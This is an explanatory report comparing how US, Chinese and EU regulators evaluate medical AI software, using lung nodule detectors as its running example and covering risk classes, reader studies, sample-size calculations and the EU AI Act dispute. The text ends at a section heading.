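# How China, the EU and the US approve medical AI, and what this shows about verifying AI safety across borders

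## What do regulators check before AI medical software can be sold?

Most medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on examples to do one narrow job, such as finding a tumour on a scan or warning that a patient may be developing sepsis. Companies generally may not sell such software for use on patients until an independent body has examined it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this centrally. In China, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves the riskiest devices and all imported ones of middle or high risk. In the European Union, the work falls mainly to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to assess devices under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). All three systems examine the same kinds of product, often from the same companies. Medical AI is therefore one of the few areas where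 rival powers already check AI for safety side by side, which raises the question of whether they could do so for AI in general.

The example throughout is software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. A nodule is a small spot in the lung, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. A CT scan shows the chest as a long stack of thin slices, and small spots are easy to overlook. *Application value of a computer-aided diagnosis and management system* cites earlier studies suggesting that people reading scans may miss 10–31% of small nodules. Fujifilm's version of the software, which the FDA cleared on 27 May 2026, is typical. It fetches a scan from the hospital's image archive, looks for nodules of 4 mm and above, draws a box around each one and measures it, according to *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* (2026), a copy of the FDA letter and Fujifilm's summary published by the consultancy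 Innolitics. The radiologist sees the boxes laid over the original images.

### Intended purpose and risk class

A medical device is a product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2024) explains that US law defines a device largely by its intended use, and that scheduling or note-taking tools for hospitals rarely qualify. A neural network sold to a laboratory for counting spots in an archive of old images would probably fall outside device law, but the same network becomes a device once its maker offers it to radiologists for finding nodules in patients. Because it runs separately from the scanner, unlike the program that operates the CT machine itself, it is "software as a medical device", a term that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary body of regulators, defined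 in 2013.

The maker's statement of purpose also determines what the regulator has to examine. Fujifilm's statement covers people in lung cancer screening, requires both lungs in the picture, and excludes telling benign spots from malignant ones. To claim that its software can judge malignancy, a company would need different evidence. China has a detailed but not legally binding review guideline for this type of product, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* (2024), hereafter "the nodule guideline". Its sample statement of purpose covers nodules of 4 mm and above, restricts use to trained physicians, and rules out using the software as the sole basis for a clinical decision. This is close to what Fujifilm wrote for the FDA.

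A device's purpose largely decides its risk class, which sets how strictly regulators review it. Stern's American examples run from tongue depressors in Class I, which need only general manufacturing controls, to implants and life-sustaining devices in Class III, which typically need clinical studies. Class II lies between them, and most Class II devices reach the market when the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA puts nodule software in Class II, while the NMPA puts it in Class III. In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis starts at Class IIa and moves up to IIb or III as the possible harm grows (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*). The three systems use similar numerals for classes that don't correspond, so a Chinese reviewer learns rather little from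 an American Class II rating.

### The usual chain of checks

Regulators start by checking the company's quality system, the set of procedures it uses to design, document and correct its products. The FDA's letter to Fujifilm, for example, holds the company to clauses of ISO 13485, the international standard for such systems. AI adds some unusual duties. The Beijing drug regulator's draft inspection guide (北京市药品监督管理局's *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*) requires different people to label the training scans, review the labels and settle disagreements, because a wrong label spoils the training and can also spoil the test.

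Regulators next check the software and its risks. Beijing Infervision, a Chinese company whose nodule detector the FDA cleared in July 2020, tested the individual components, then their integration, then the whole system, according to the filing reproduced by Innolitics. It also analysed risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management. The nodule guideline includes a table of hazards for makers to work through. A false mark can lead to overdiagnosis, a missed nodule can delay diagnosis, and a wrong diameter can mislead the physician. The guideline gives such software the most severe software safety rating.

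Clinical evidence usually has two parts. In a standalone test, the maker runs the software on scans that experts have already labeled. In a reader study, radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Fujifilm had 15 radiologists read 300 scans, 100 with nodules and 200 without. With the software, their accuracy rose from 0.768 to 0.835 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they read each scan about 45 seconds faster. Infervision's study of 10 radiologists and 249 scans found a gain of 0.073 on a related scale that also requires readers to mark the right location (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.125). The gain is statistically significant, though its lower bound is small.

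Reader studies can be biased because a radiologist may remember a scan from the first reading. *医学影像人工智能医疗器械临床试验统计学设计要点专家共识* (Guo 郭, Li 李 and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese expert consensus on trials of imaging AI, therefore recommends a gap of at least four weeks between readings. It also recommends at least five readers, and says that the FDA and China's device evaluation centre both suggest reader studies. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment*, a non-binding guidance from 2022, lists further sources of bias in studies that reuse old scans.

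Labels give users instructions based on the results. Under the nodule guideline, the maker must list compatible scanners and settings, warn against relying on scans blurred by heavy breathing or metal, and tell physicians to confirm every result themselves. Monitoring begins after sale. In the US, Stern notes, manufacturers and hospitals must report harm linked to a device, and the FDA can order a recall.

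### Sensitivity, specificity and the size of a test

These checks repeatedly use two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a nodule on which the software marks one, and specificity is the share of scans without a nodule that it leaves unmarked. Neither is very useful alone, because software that marked every scan would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

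One scan can hold several nodules and several false marks, so makers of nodule detectors often count nodule by nodule and report false marks per scan. Fujifilm's software had a sensitivity of 78.3% and made 0.76 false marks per scan, or about three for every four scans. Such figures depend on whether a scan counts as positive if it contains any nodule or only one above 4 mm, and on how far the software's box must overlap the experts' box to count as a hit. Two companies that define these differently can report the same sensitivity but have measured different things. The nodule guideline requires makers to state both definitions.

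How many scans are enough? Suppose a regulator will accept the software only if its sensitivity is above 0.80, and the maker expects 0.85 from earlier work. (The 0.80 is for illustration. Under the nodule guideline makers propose their own thresholds and have to justify them.) Call the required value P0 and the expected value P1. The standard formula for the number of scans with nodules is:

n = [1.96·√(P0(1−P0)) + 0.84·√(P1(1−P1))]² / (P1−P0)²

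The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance that software with a true sensitivity of only 0.80 gets through. The 0.84 gives software that really reaches 0.85 an 80% chance of success. Both are the usual values in China's guidance on device trials, *医疗器械临床试验设计指导原则* (2018), where P0 is the "target value", the lowest standard that the field accepts. Putting in the numbers:

- 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) = 1.96 × 0.400 = 0.784
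- 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.84 × 0.357 = 0.300
- (0.784 + 0.300)² = 1.175
- 1.175 / 0.05² = 470

The maker needs about 470 scans with nodules, and the software has to succeed on about 393 of them, or 83.6%. The smaller the gap between P0 and P1, the more scans the maker needs. If it expects a success rate of 0.90, it needs about 108 scans. If it expects 0.82, it needs about 3,060.

Those 470 scans are only the ones with nodules, and specificity needs a separate calculation for scans without them. Guo and colleagues also point out that a maker who recruits patients as they come, instead of picking scans from an archive, must divide the number of positive cases needed by the share of patients who have the condition. If one patient in four has a nodule, the maker needs 1,880 patients to get 470 scans with nodules.

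The Chinese trial guidance also has a separate method for diagnostic tests, which only requires the maker to estimate sensitivity to within a chosen error. If the expected sensitivity is 85% and the error is five percentage points either way, that takes about 196 scans. This trial is much cheaper but weaker, because if the software's true sensitivity were 85%, the trial would establish that it exceeds 80% at most about half the time. Fujifilm's 100 scans with nodules gave an interval from 71.0% to 84.8%, which is far too wide to establish a minimum of 80%. The FDA instead assessed whether the software was substantially equivalent to an older detector, ClearRead CT.

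### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

A reviewer can check a program that calculates drug doses by reading its rules and testing it on extreme inputs. A neural network has no such rules to read, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. What it does well depends on the scans it trained on.

The FDA filing for Coreline Soft's nodule detector, available on Innolitics, recommends using it only with one family of Siemens scanners because the company had validated it mostly on images from those scanners. The standalone test covered 282 scans from three American sites, according to Innolitics (2023). Inspecting the code would not show how the detector performs on another manufacturer's scanner, so someone would have to test it there.

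Much of the nodule guideline deals with this problem. Makers must collect scans from all the main regions of China and may not pick scans to improve the result. They must prove that no scan appears in more than one of the sets for training, tuning and testing, since otherwise the software could score well on scans already used to develop it. They break the results down by nodule size (4–5 mm, 5–8 mm, 8–10 mm, 10–30 mm), scanner manufacturer, radiation dose and patient age, among other things. If the software does badly in some group, the maker has to explain why and write a restriction into the instructions. Makers often don't publish this kind of information. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure that makers disclose the demographic diversity of the training data for fewer than 30% of AI devices.

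Errors are also hard to foresee. China's 2019 review points, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, describe deep learning as a black-box algorithm that relies on large amounts of data and computing power, and direct reviewers to data quality, performance on unfamiliar cases and clinical risk. Reviewers thus judge the software mostly by its behaviour on a sample, which can miss rare cases. If an unusual anatomy appears in one scan in a thousand, a test of 470 scans has about a 62% chance of containing no example of it, and even a perfect score would then not show how the software handles it.

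A model can change after regulators clear it. The FDA cleared one version of Siemens' nodule detector in March 2020 (Innolitics, 2020), and at least two later versions followed. Innolitics' *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)* reports a comparison of the latest of the three with its predecessor on 712 cases. In a mode for solid nodules only, the newer version was no worse at finding them and made fewer false marks. Each version needed its own evidence, because a model that improves in one respect can get worse in another.

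### A ladder of agreement between regulators

Infervision is based in Beijing, but it had to make its case to the FDA from scratch, with American board-certified radiologists as readers. Regulators could spare companies some or all of that work, depending on how much they agree with one another.

| Rung | What regulators have in common | What it would mean for nodule software |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The same definitions | "Software as a medical device" covers the same products everywhere |
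| Shared technical standards | The same written methods | The maker does one risk analysis, by one method |
| Shared evidence | Acceptance of the same test results | One reader study goes into several applications, and each regulator judges it alone |
| Reliance | One regulator uses another's assessment and stays responsible for its own decision | NMPA reviewers read the FDA's assessment, then decide |
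| Mutual recognition | An agreement to accept each other's assessments as equal | Approval in one market counts in the other |

Regulators can adopt shared terms, standards and evidence without negotiating. The nodule guideline lists two FDA guidances on computer-assisted detection among its references, and it uses China's national version of ISO 14971, the standard that Infervision used in its US filing. In this process, called convergence, rules grow more alike with or without an agreement, but each regulator still makes its own judgements. Reliance is a bigger step because a regulator has to trust the judgement of another authority, whose staff it did not train and whose mistakes it will have to answer for.

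People also use "verification" for two different activities. Safety verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether an AI system meets a stated safety requirement, as FDA staff do when they review Fujifilm's reader study. Verification of an agreement means that one state checks whether another is keeping a commitment. Suppose China and the United States agreed not to approve nodule software tested on fewer than 470 scans with nodules. American officials would need access to Chinese files, or some other way to find out whether the NMPA was rejecting software with smaller studies. A company has good reason to give the regulator its file because it wants approval, but a government secretly breaking the agreement would have good reason to withhold its files.

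## How does the United States evaluate AI medical software?

An American company's FDA filing depends on which of three routes its product takes to market. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) ties each route to a risk class. Most AI devices are in Class II and go through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the "predicate". A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it can go through De Novo classification instead. Class III devices need premarket approval.

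### The three routes

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, counting only the days when it has the file. For the AI devices of 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies. The FDA also lets some private organisations review 510(k) files, but they have handled only about 3% of those for AI devices.

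In a De Novo request, the maker argues that the FDA can keep a new kind of device reasonably safe and effective without premarket approval. General controls, such as the duty to report harm, apply to every device, and the FDA can add special controls for the new type. For software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, the special controls in the Federal Register (2020) require the maker to describe the algorithm and its limitations in detail and to set its test protocols in advance. The FDA aims to decide on a De Novo request within 150 days. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type that other companies can then use. The formal order can come much later. For one type of machine-learning software that measures things on scans, the FDA (2026) issued its order in June 2026, more than three years after the classification took effect.

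For premarket approval, the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, not by comparison with an older product. The first AI device on the FDA's list, PAPNET, took this route in 1995. It rechecked Pap smears. The FDA can also move a type of device to a lower class once it understands the risks better. Detection software for mammograms started in Class III in the 1990s, and the FDA moved it to Class II in January 2020.

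### Substantial equivalence and chains of predicates

A 510(k) reviewer checks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and works in the same way. If it works differently, the reviewer considers whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The reviewer also checks whether the test results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

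A company might build a nodule detector on a neural network when the predicate uses an older kind of pattern recognition. The technology is different, but the reviewer still wants to know how many nodules the software misses and how many false marks it makes, and the company can answer with tests. If the software also gives each nodule a cancer score, it has a new purpose, and a device that only draws boxes around nodules can't serve as the predicate.

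Chains form because a cleared device can itself serve as a predicate. Fujifilm's detector reached the market by comparison with ClearRead CT, and the next company can compare its product with Fujifilm's. FDA clearance letters, such as the one for CuraRad-ICH, a triage product for brain scans (FDA, 2020), use standard wording that refers to devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when the main US device law took effect, or to devices the FDA has since reclassified. A De Novo grant starts a new chain. In 2018, the FDA classified software that both detects and helps diagnose suspicious findings on scans, and PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* notes that later products of that type can use 510(k), which is less work for their makers.

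The obvious worry is drift. A predicate doesn't have to be the best product on the market, or a recent one. Say that reviewers accept a new detector if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predicate's, and that the first detector in the chain finds 85% of nodules. If each of the next five products uses up the whole allowance, the last one finds 75%, and every single comparison along the way was in order. (The numbers are for illustration.)

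That is a worst case. Makers usually want to sell an improvement, as Siemens did with its newest nodule detector. Reader studies also limit the drift, because their benchmark is the unaided radiologist rather than the predicate.

### What goes into an imaging file

How much testing the FDA expects depends on what the software does with the image. For a simple tool that measures something, such as the volume of a nodule the radiologist has already found, technical tests may be enough. Detection software often needs a clinical performance assessment too, and a company that leaves it out risks delay or refusal, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) gives the FDA's recommendations for detection software, whether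 built into a scanner or sold as an add-on.

Fujifilm's submission included both a standalone test and a reader study. The reader study is necessary because standalone results can't show how much the software adds to a doctor's own reading. Suppose the software and a radiologist working alone each find 80 of 100 nodules. If their misses are independent, together they find about 96, because both miss only 20% of 20%. If they miss the same 20, the software adds nothing, though its standalone sensitivity is still 80%. A reader study also shows whether the software's false marks mislead radiologists.

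If the software can connect to the internet, the company must also file a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. Congress added this requirement in 2022.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled device software should submit and how they should manage the product over its lifetime, but it has not yet finalized it. The final version is on the FDA's agenda, but only on the lower-priority "B-list", and the agency's device news log, *CDRH New* (2026), listed no final version up to 24 September 2026. In the meantime companies work from the draft, the 2022 imaging guidance and what the FDA tells them in meetings, though FDA guidance is not binding even when final.

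### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. By IntuitionLabs' count it had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about 1,450, published in June, is lower because the list grows quickly. The FDA authorised 42 of these devices in the two decades to 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* splits the 1,614 by route:

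| Route | What the maker has to show | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | That general controls, with or without special ones, are enough for a new type | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 21 | 1.3% |

Radiology accounts for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, AuntMinnie's news report on a study led by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani. Pathology has nine devices and psychiatry has none. About two thirds of the 740 manufacturers have only one authorised AI device.

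These totals may be too low, because the FDA warns on the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive. Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI terms in the public summaries, so they can miss a product whose summary doesn't use those terms. They also add devices late. An analysis of the October 2023 version of the list counted 108 devices for that year so far, while the September 2026 version has 170 for the same months.

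Hospitals do not necessarily use the products on the list. IntuitionLabs reports that by mid-2024, the agency that runs Medicare had assigned payment to only about 10 of the devices.

### How much clinical evidence cleared devices had

Very few of these devices reached the market with a trial showing that patients did better. IntuitionLabs cites a *JAMA Health Forum* study of 691 devices on the list in 2023. Randomised trial data were cited for only 1.6% of them, and patients' health outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%. Companies recalled 5.8% of the devices, or about 40, mostly because of software defects. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised devices, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 43%.

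Both studies relied on published information, and the FDA states that its summaries leave out most of what companies may submit. A device with no published validation may have had a decent reader study in its confidential file. The 43% figure is therefore a good measure of what doctors, hospitals and foreign regulators can find out, but not of what FDA reviewers saw. The finding on randomised trials is probably more accurate, because a company that had paid for such a trial would have a strong reason to publicise it.

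Is that a scandal? Not necessarily. A nodule detector draws boxes on a scan that a radiologist is reading anyway, so if the software misses a nodule, the patient should be roughly where they would have been without it. The FDA has also reviewed many products of this kind and knows how they tend to fail. And a trial that measures health outcomes can be enormous. Suppose that 2% of the people in a screening programme die of lung cancer during the follow-up period, and that better detection would cut this to 1.8%. With the usual error rates (the 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula for sensitivity), the number of people needed in each group is:

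n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.982) / (0.02 − 0.018)² ≈ 73,000

Testing the product this way would mean following about 146,000 people for years, and its maker would probably have replaced it several times by the end. A reader study like Fujifilm's needs only a few hundred scans.

This defence depends on radiologists reading scans as carefully with the software as without it. A radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at the parts of the scan it leaves unmarked, and then a miss by the software does leave the patient worse off. A reader study can in principle detect this, but the radiologists in it know they are being scored, so they may read more carefully than usual.

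Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA to go further and drop most of the review for experienced companies. The petition covered four types of radiology software, for detection, diagnosis and triage. It would have let a company that already held a 510(k) clearance launch further products without one, on conditions that included a plan for monitoring them after sale. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's complaint that makers often offer only narrow versions of their products in the US because each addition needs a new filing.

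The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency mainly argued that one clearance shows that one product was good enough, but is weak evidence of how well the company will develop the next. The FDA cited its own records for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared over several years, always partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had already had such software cleared. The FDA also rejected the idea that radiologists would notice errors in routine use, because a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

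The record of holds is the strongest evidence in the dispute, although it comes from the FDA and covers one type of product. It suggests that even experienced companies make mistakes in their testing and that reviewers catch them, which supports 510(k) and weakens the petition. Most of the public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) also opposed it but agreed that the petition addressed a real problem. In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai maintained that commenters broadly agreed that a gap between the US and other countries is hurting American patients. The question is still open, and on 16 September 2026 the FDA's news log listed a Federal Register notice on exempting these same kinds of software from 510(k).

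If evidence before sale remains limited, evidence after sale matters more, but the FDA is less sure of its powers after sale. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered the agency to assess whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in practice. Makers can already get some future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

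### Software that the FDA does not review

Congress took some software out of the FDA's hands altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded programs for hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and a summary by CITI Program, which trains research staff, go through the conditions. The software must meet all four:

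- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations. Software that advises patients directly generally counts as a device.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently.

A nodule detector fails the first condition, however simple it is. But a program could meet all four conditions if it took the nodule's size from the radiologist's report, added the patient's age and smoking history, and showed the doctor which follow-up scan the guidelines suggest and why. It could then reach hospitals without any FDA review, although bad advice from it could delay a cancer diagnosis just as a missed nodule could. A neural network that gave the same advice without an explanation would probably fail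 the fourth condition.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January 2026. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The clearest loosening concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) judges that the agency kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which they find unusual for changes of this size.

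Some companies design their tools to avoid FDA regulation, for example by not making medical claims, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026). Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describes developers who remove urgent alerts, or avoid showing a doctor the exact probability of a risk such as sepsis, because those features could turn the software into a device. Reason, a libertarian think tank, concludes that doctors end up with weaker tools. One could equally conclude that the exemption is too generous, since no reviewer checks the software that qualifies for it. Choosing between these views requires knowing how often exempt software gives bad advice, and the FDA has no routine way of finding that out.

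Models that a hospital builds for its own patients fit this scheme badly, because the hospital both develops and uses them and does not sell them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, and that three experts backed his plan.

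There is a good technical basis for hospitals building and testing their own models. A company's nodule detector has to work on scanners and patients that its developers never saw, while a hospital's own model only has to work at that hospital, which can test it on its own scans every month. But a hospital that builds, tests and uses a model is checking its own work, and its staff may be slow to notice that the model has got worse after the hospital buys a new scanner.

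## How does the European Union evaluate AI medical software?

A company that wants to sell a nodule detector in the EU chooses a notified body, usually a private business, and pays it to assess the product, rather than applying to a government agency. If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on its software and sell it in every member state. These rules come from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. A second law, the AI Act, will add requirements for most AI devices from August 2028, although the EU is considering withdrawing most of those requirements.

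### Rule 11 and the risk classes

Under the MDR, a device falls into Class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) or III (high). The maker works out the class from a list of rules, and Rule 11 deals with software. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, reproduces the rule and warns that it could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. Its thresholds are:

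- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa.
- It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or an operation.
- It moves up to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors the body's processes is in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
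- All other software is in Class I.

The step from Class I to Class IIa matters most to the manufacturer, because a company can itself declare that ordinary Class I software meets the rules, but a notified body must assess software in any higher class.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities meet under the Commission's chairmanship, publishes non-binding guidance, MDCG 2019-11, with a table that classifies software by the patient's condition and by how much depends on the software's output. Software that makes the diagnosis ranks above software that drives the next step in care, which ranks above software that only informs the doctor. A literal reading of the classification rule would put almost any software used on seriously ill patients in Class III, including programs that only remind a doctor of something, whereas the table puts a program that only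 informs the care of a critically ill patient in IIa. A lung nodule detector would probably be in Class III on the literal reading, because a missed lung cancer can kill. On the table it could be in IIa, IIb or III, depending on how the assessor describes what its boxes do for the radiologist.

### What a notified body checks

The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews its technical documentation, which includes the clinical evaluation. The clinical evaluation is the maker's case that the device works in patients and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For software, the guidance MDCG (2020) splits this case into three parts. The maker of a nodule detector would first show that nodules on a CT scan are linked to lung cancer, which the medical literature has already established. It would then show that the software reliably finds nodules on test scans, and finally that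 it does so in the patients and hospitals it is intended for.

The maker can also use clinical data from an equivalent device. Unlike equivalence to a predicate device in the US, equivalence in the EU only lets the maker use that data as evidence, and the new device must still meet the MDR's safety and performance requirements itself.

For Class IIa and most Class IIb devices, the notified body examines the documentation of only a sample of products. If a company has ten IIa products of one kind, the notified body might read the documentation for one before issuing the certificate and for others during later audits. It inspects the company at least once a year, and the company has to renew its certificate at least every five years.

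Hospitals can make and use their own AI devices in-house without a notified body if no product on the market meets their patients' needs equally well. A hospital could not use this exemption for its own nodule detector, for example, if a commercial one served its patients as well. The US has no equivalent route.

### Fifty-one assessors and one database

By December 2025, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Each answers to the authority of the country that designated it, so two of them could judge the same nodule detector differently. The Commission's evaluation of the MDR found that the process for designating notified bodies is slow and fragmented, which leads to uneven oversight and then to diverging assessments.

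A company might also look for the most lenient notified body, especially since it pays the fee. The MDR limits this by barring a company from applying to two notified bodies for the same assessment at once and requiring it to tell a new one about earlier refusals. These rules stop a company from collecting several opinions and choosing the most favorable, but it can still start with a notified body that has a reputation for leniency.

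The public record is too thin to measure how often assessments of medical AI diverge. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's list of AI devices, and its device database, EUDAMED, was incomplete for years. Registration of companies, new devices and certificates became compulsory on 28 May 2026, and makers of products already on sale had until late November to add them. Anyone can now look up a device's maker, risk class, certificate and notified body, but not whether it uses AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) lists 34 core items that makers would enter for each device, none of which concerns AI.

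The evidence behind a certificate is even harder to find. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so the maker of a IIa or IIb nodule detector doesn't have to publish one. Fujifilm's FDA summary, by contrast, gives the number of scans, the sensitivity and the result of the reader study. A Chinese or American reviewer who wanted to learn from a European assessment of a similar product would usually have to ask the maker for it.

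### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in all sectors and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in medical devices is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. Nearly all AI devices in Class IIa and above meet both.

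"High-risk" therefore means something different in the AI Act than in the MDR. A Class IIa detector is a low-to-medium-risk device under the MDR and a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, whose preamble allows for this difference.

Some of the added duties repeat what the MDR already requires, such as risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Four of them are more specific to AI:

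- Data governance. The scans used for training and testing must be relevant and representative of the patients for whom the maker intends the software, and the maker has to look for biases in them.
- Logging. The software must automatically record events while it runs, so that someone can later reconstruct why it left a particular nodule unmarked.
- Human oversight. The maker must design the product so that radiologists can understand its limits, resist the temptation to trust it too much, and overrule it.
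- Accuracy and robustness. The software must perform consistently, cope with errors and faulty inputs, and withstand attempts to manipulate it.

A careful maker probably does much of this already, and a good notified body may ask about it under the MDR's general requirements for reliable software. The AI Act makes these practices explicit duties and has the notified body check them during its normal assessment, so the company doesn't need a second certificate from another body. The human oversight duty is meant to reduce over-reliance on the software, but the Act does not require a trial to test whether the design works.

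### The 2026 dispute

These duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay them until it had confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. The proposal did not change which products the Act covered.

The argument about coverage concerned two sections of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B, and the EU has to write any AI requirements into the law for that type of product. MedTech Europe, the German association BVMed and other industry groups wanted companies to meet all AI requirements through the MDR alone.

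Parliament largely agreed with them. In March 2026 it proposed moving all the product laws from Section A to Section B, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to do this only for machinery.

The industry's main argument is that the rules duplicate work. A maker already has a quality system, a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation under the MDR. Proving similar things again under a law written for every sector costs money without making the product safer, and the burden is heaviest for small firms. The Commission makes the same argument in its proposal on devices, warning that parallel rules could stifle innovation. The shortage of standards adds to the problem, because a notified body can't easily check the "robustness" of a nodule detector if nobody has agreed how to measure it.

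Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues the opposite. The group, which campaigns on health policy, argued that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The EU would then have to reintroduce the safeguards later, law by law, through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it. In the group's view, this would spread AI rules over many sectors with different standards without even removing the duplication. The group also argued that the uncertainty could slow hospitals' use of AI, because they need to trust a system before they adopt it.

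The MDR already covers most of what the AI Act requires for risk management, so the industry is right that a second set of documents would add little there. But the MDR has no rules comparable to the AI Act's on training data or logs, which matter most for software that learns from examples. Removing only the overlapping duties would avoid the duplication and keep the rules on data and logs.

The compromise of 7 May 2026 went roughly in this direction. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and only machinery moved. But the negotiators agreed to let the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does, makers have to meet both laws. The negotiators also replaced the Commission's conditional start with a fixed date.

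Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The EU published the law on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, and the start date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

The law narrows the term "safety component", so an AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to use no longer counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. This does little for stand-alone nodule software, which is the product itself and not a component. The law also lets device makers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A company could use such data to check whether its detector misses more nodules in one group of patients than in another.

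The third is a grace period. If a maker lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that type without the new duties as long as the design stays the same. The exemption could last for years for a machine with a fixed design. Software makers change their products often, so many would lose it at their first significant redesign, and some might put off an improvement to keep it.

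### Would the new Rule 11 lower the class of software?

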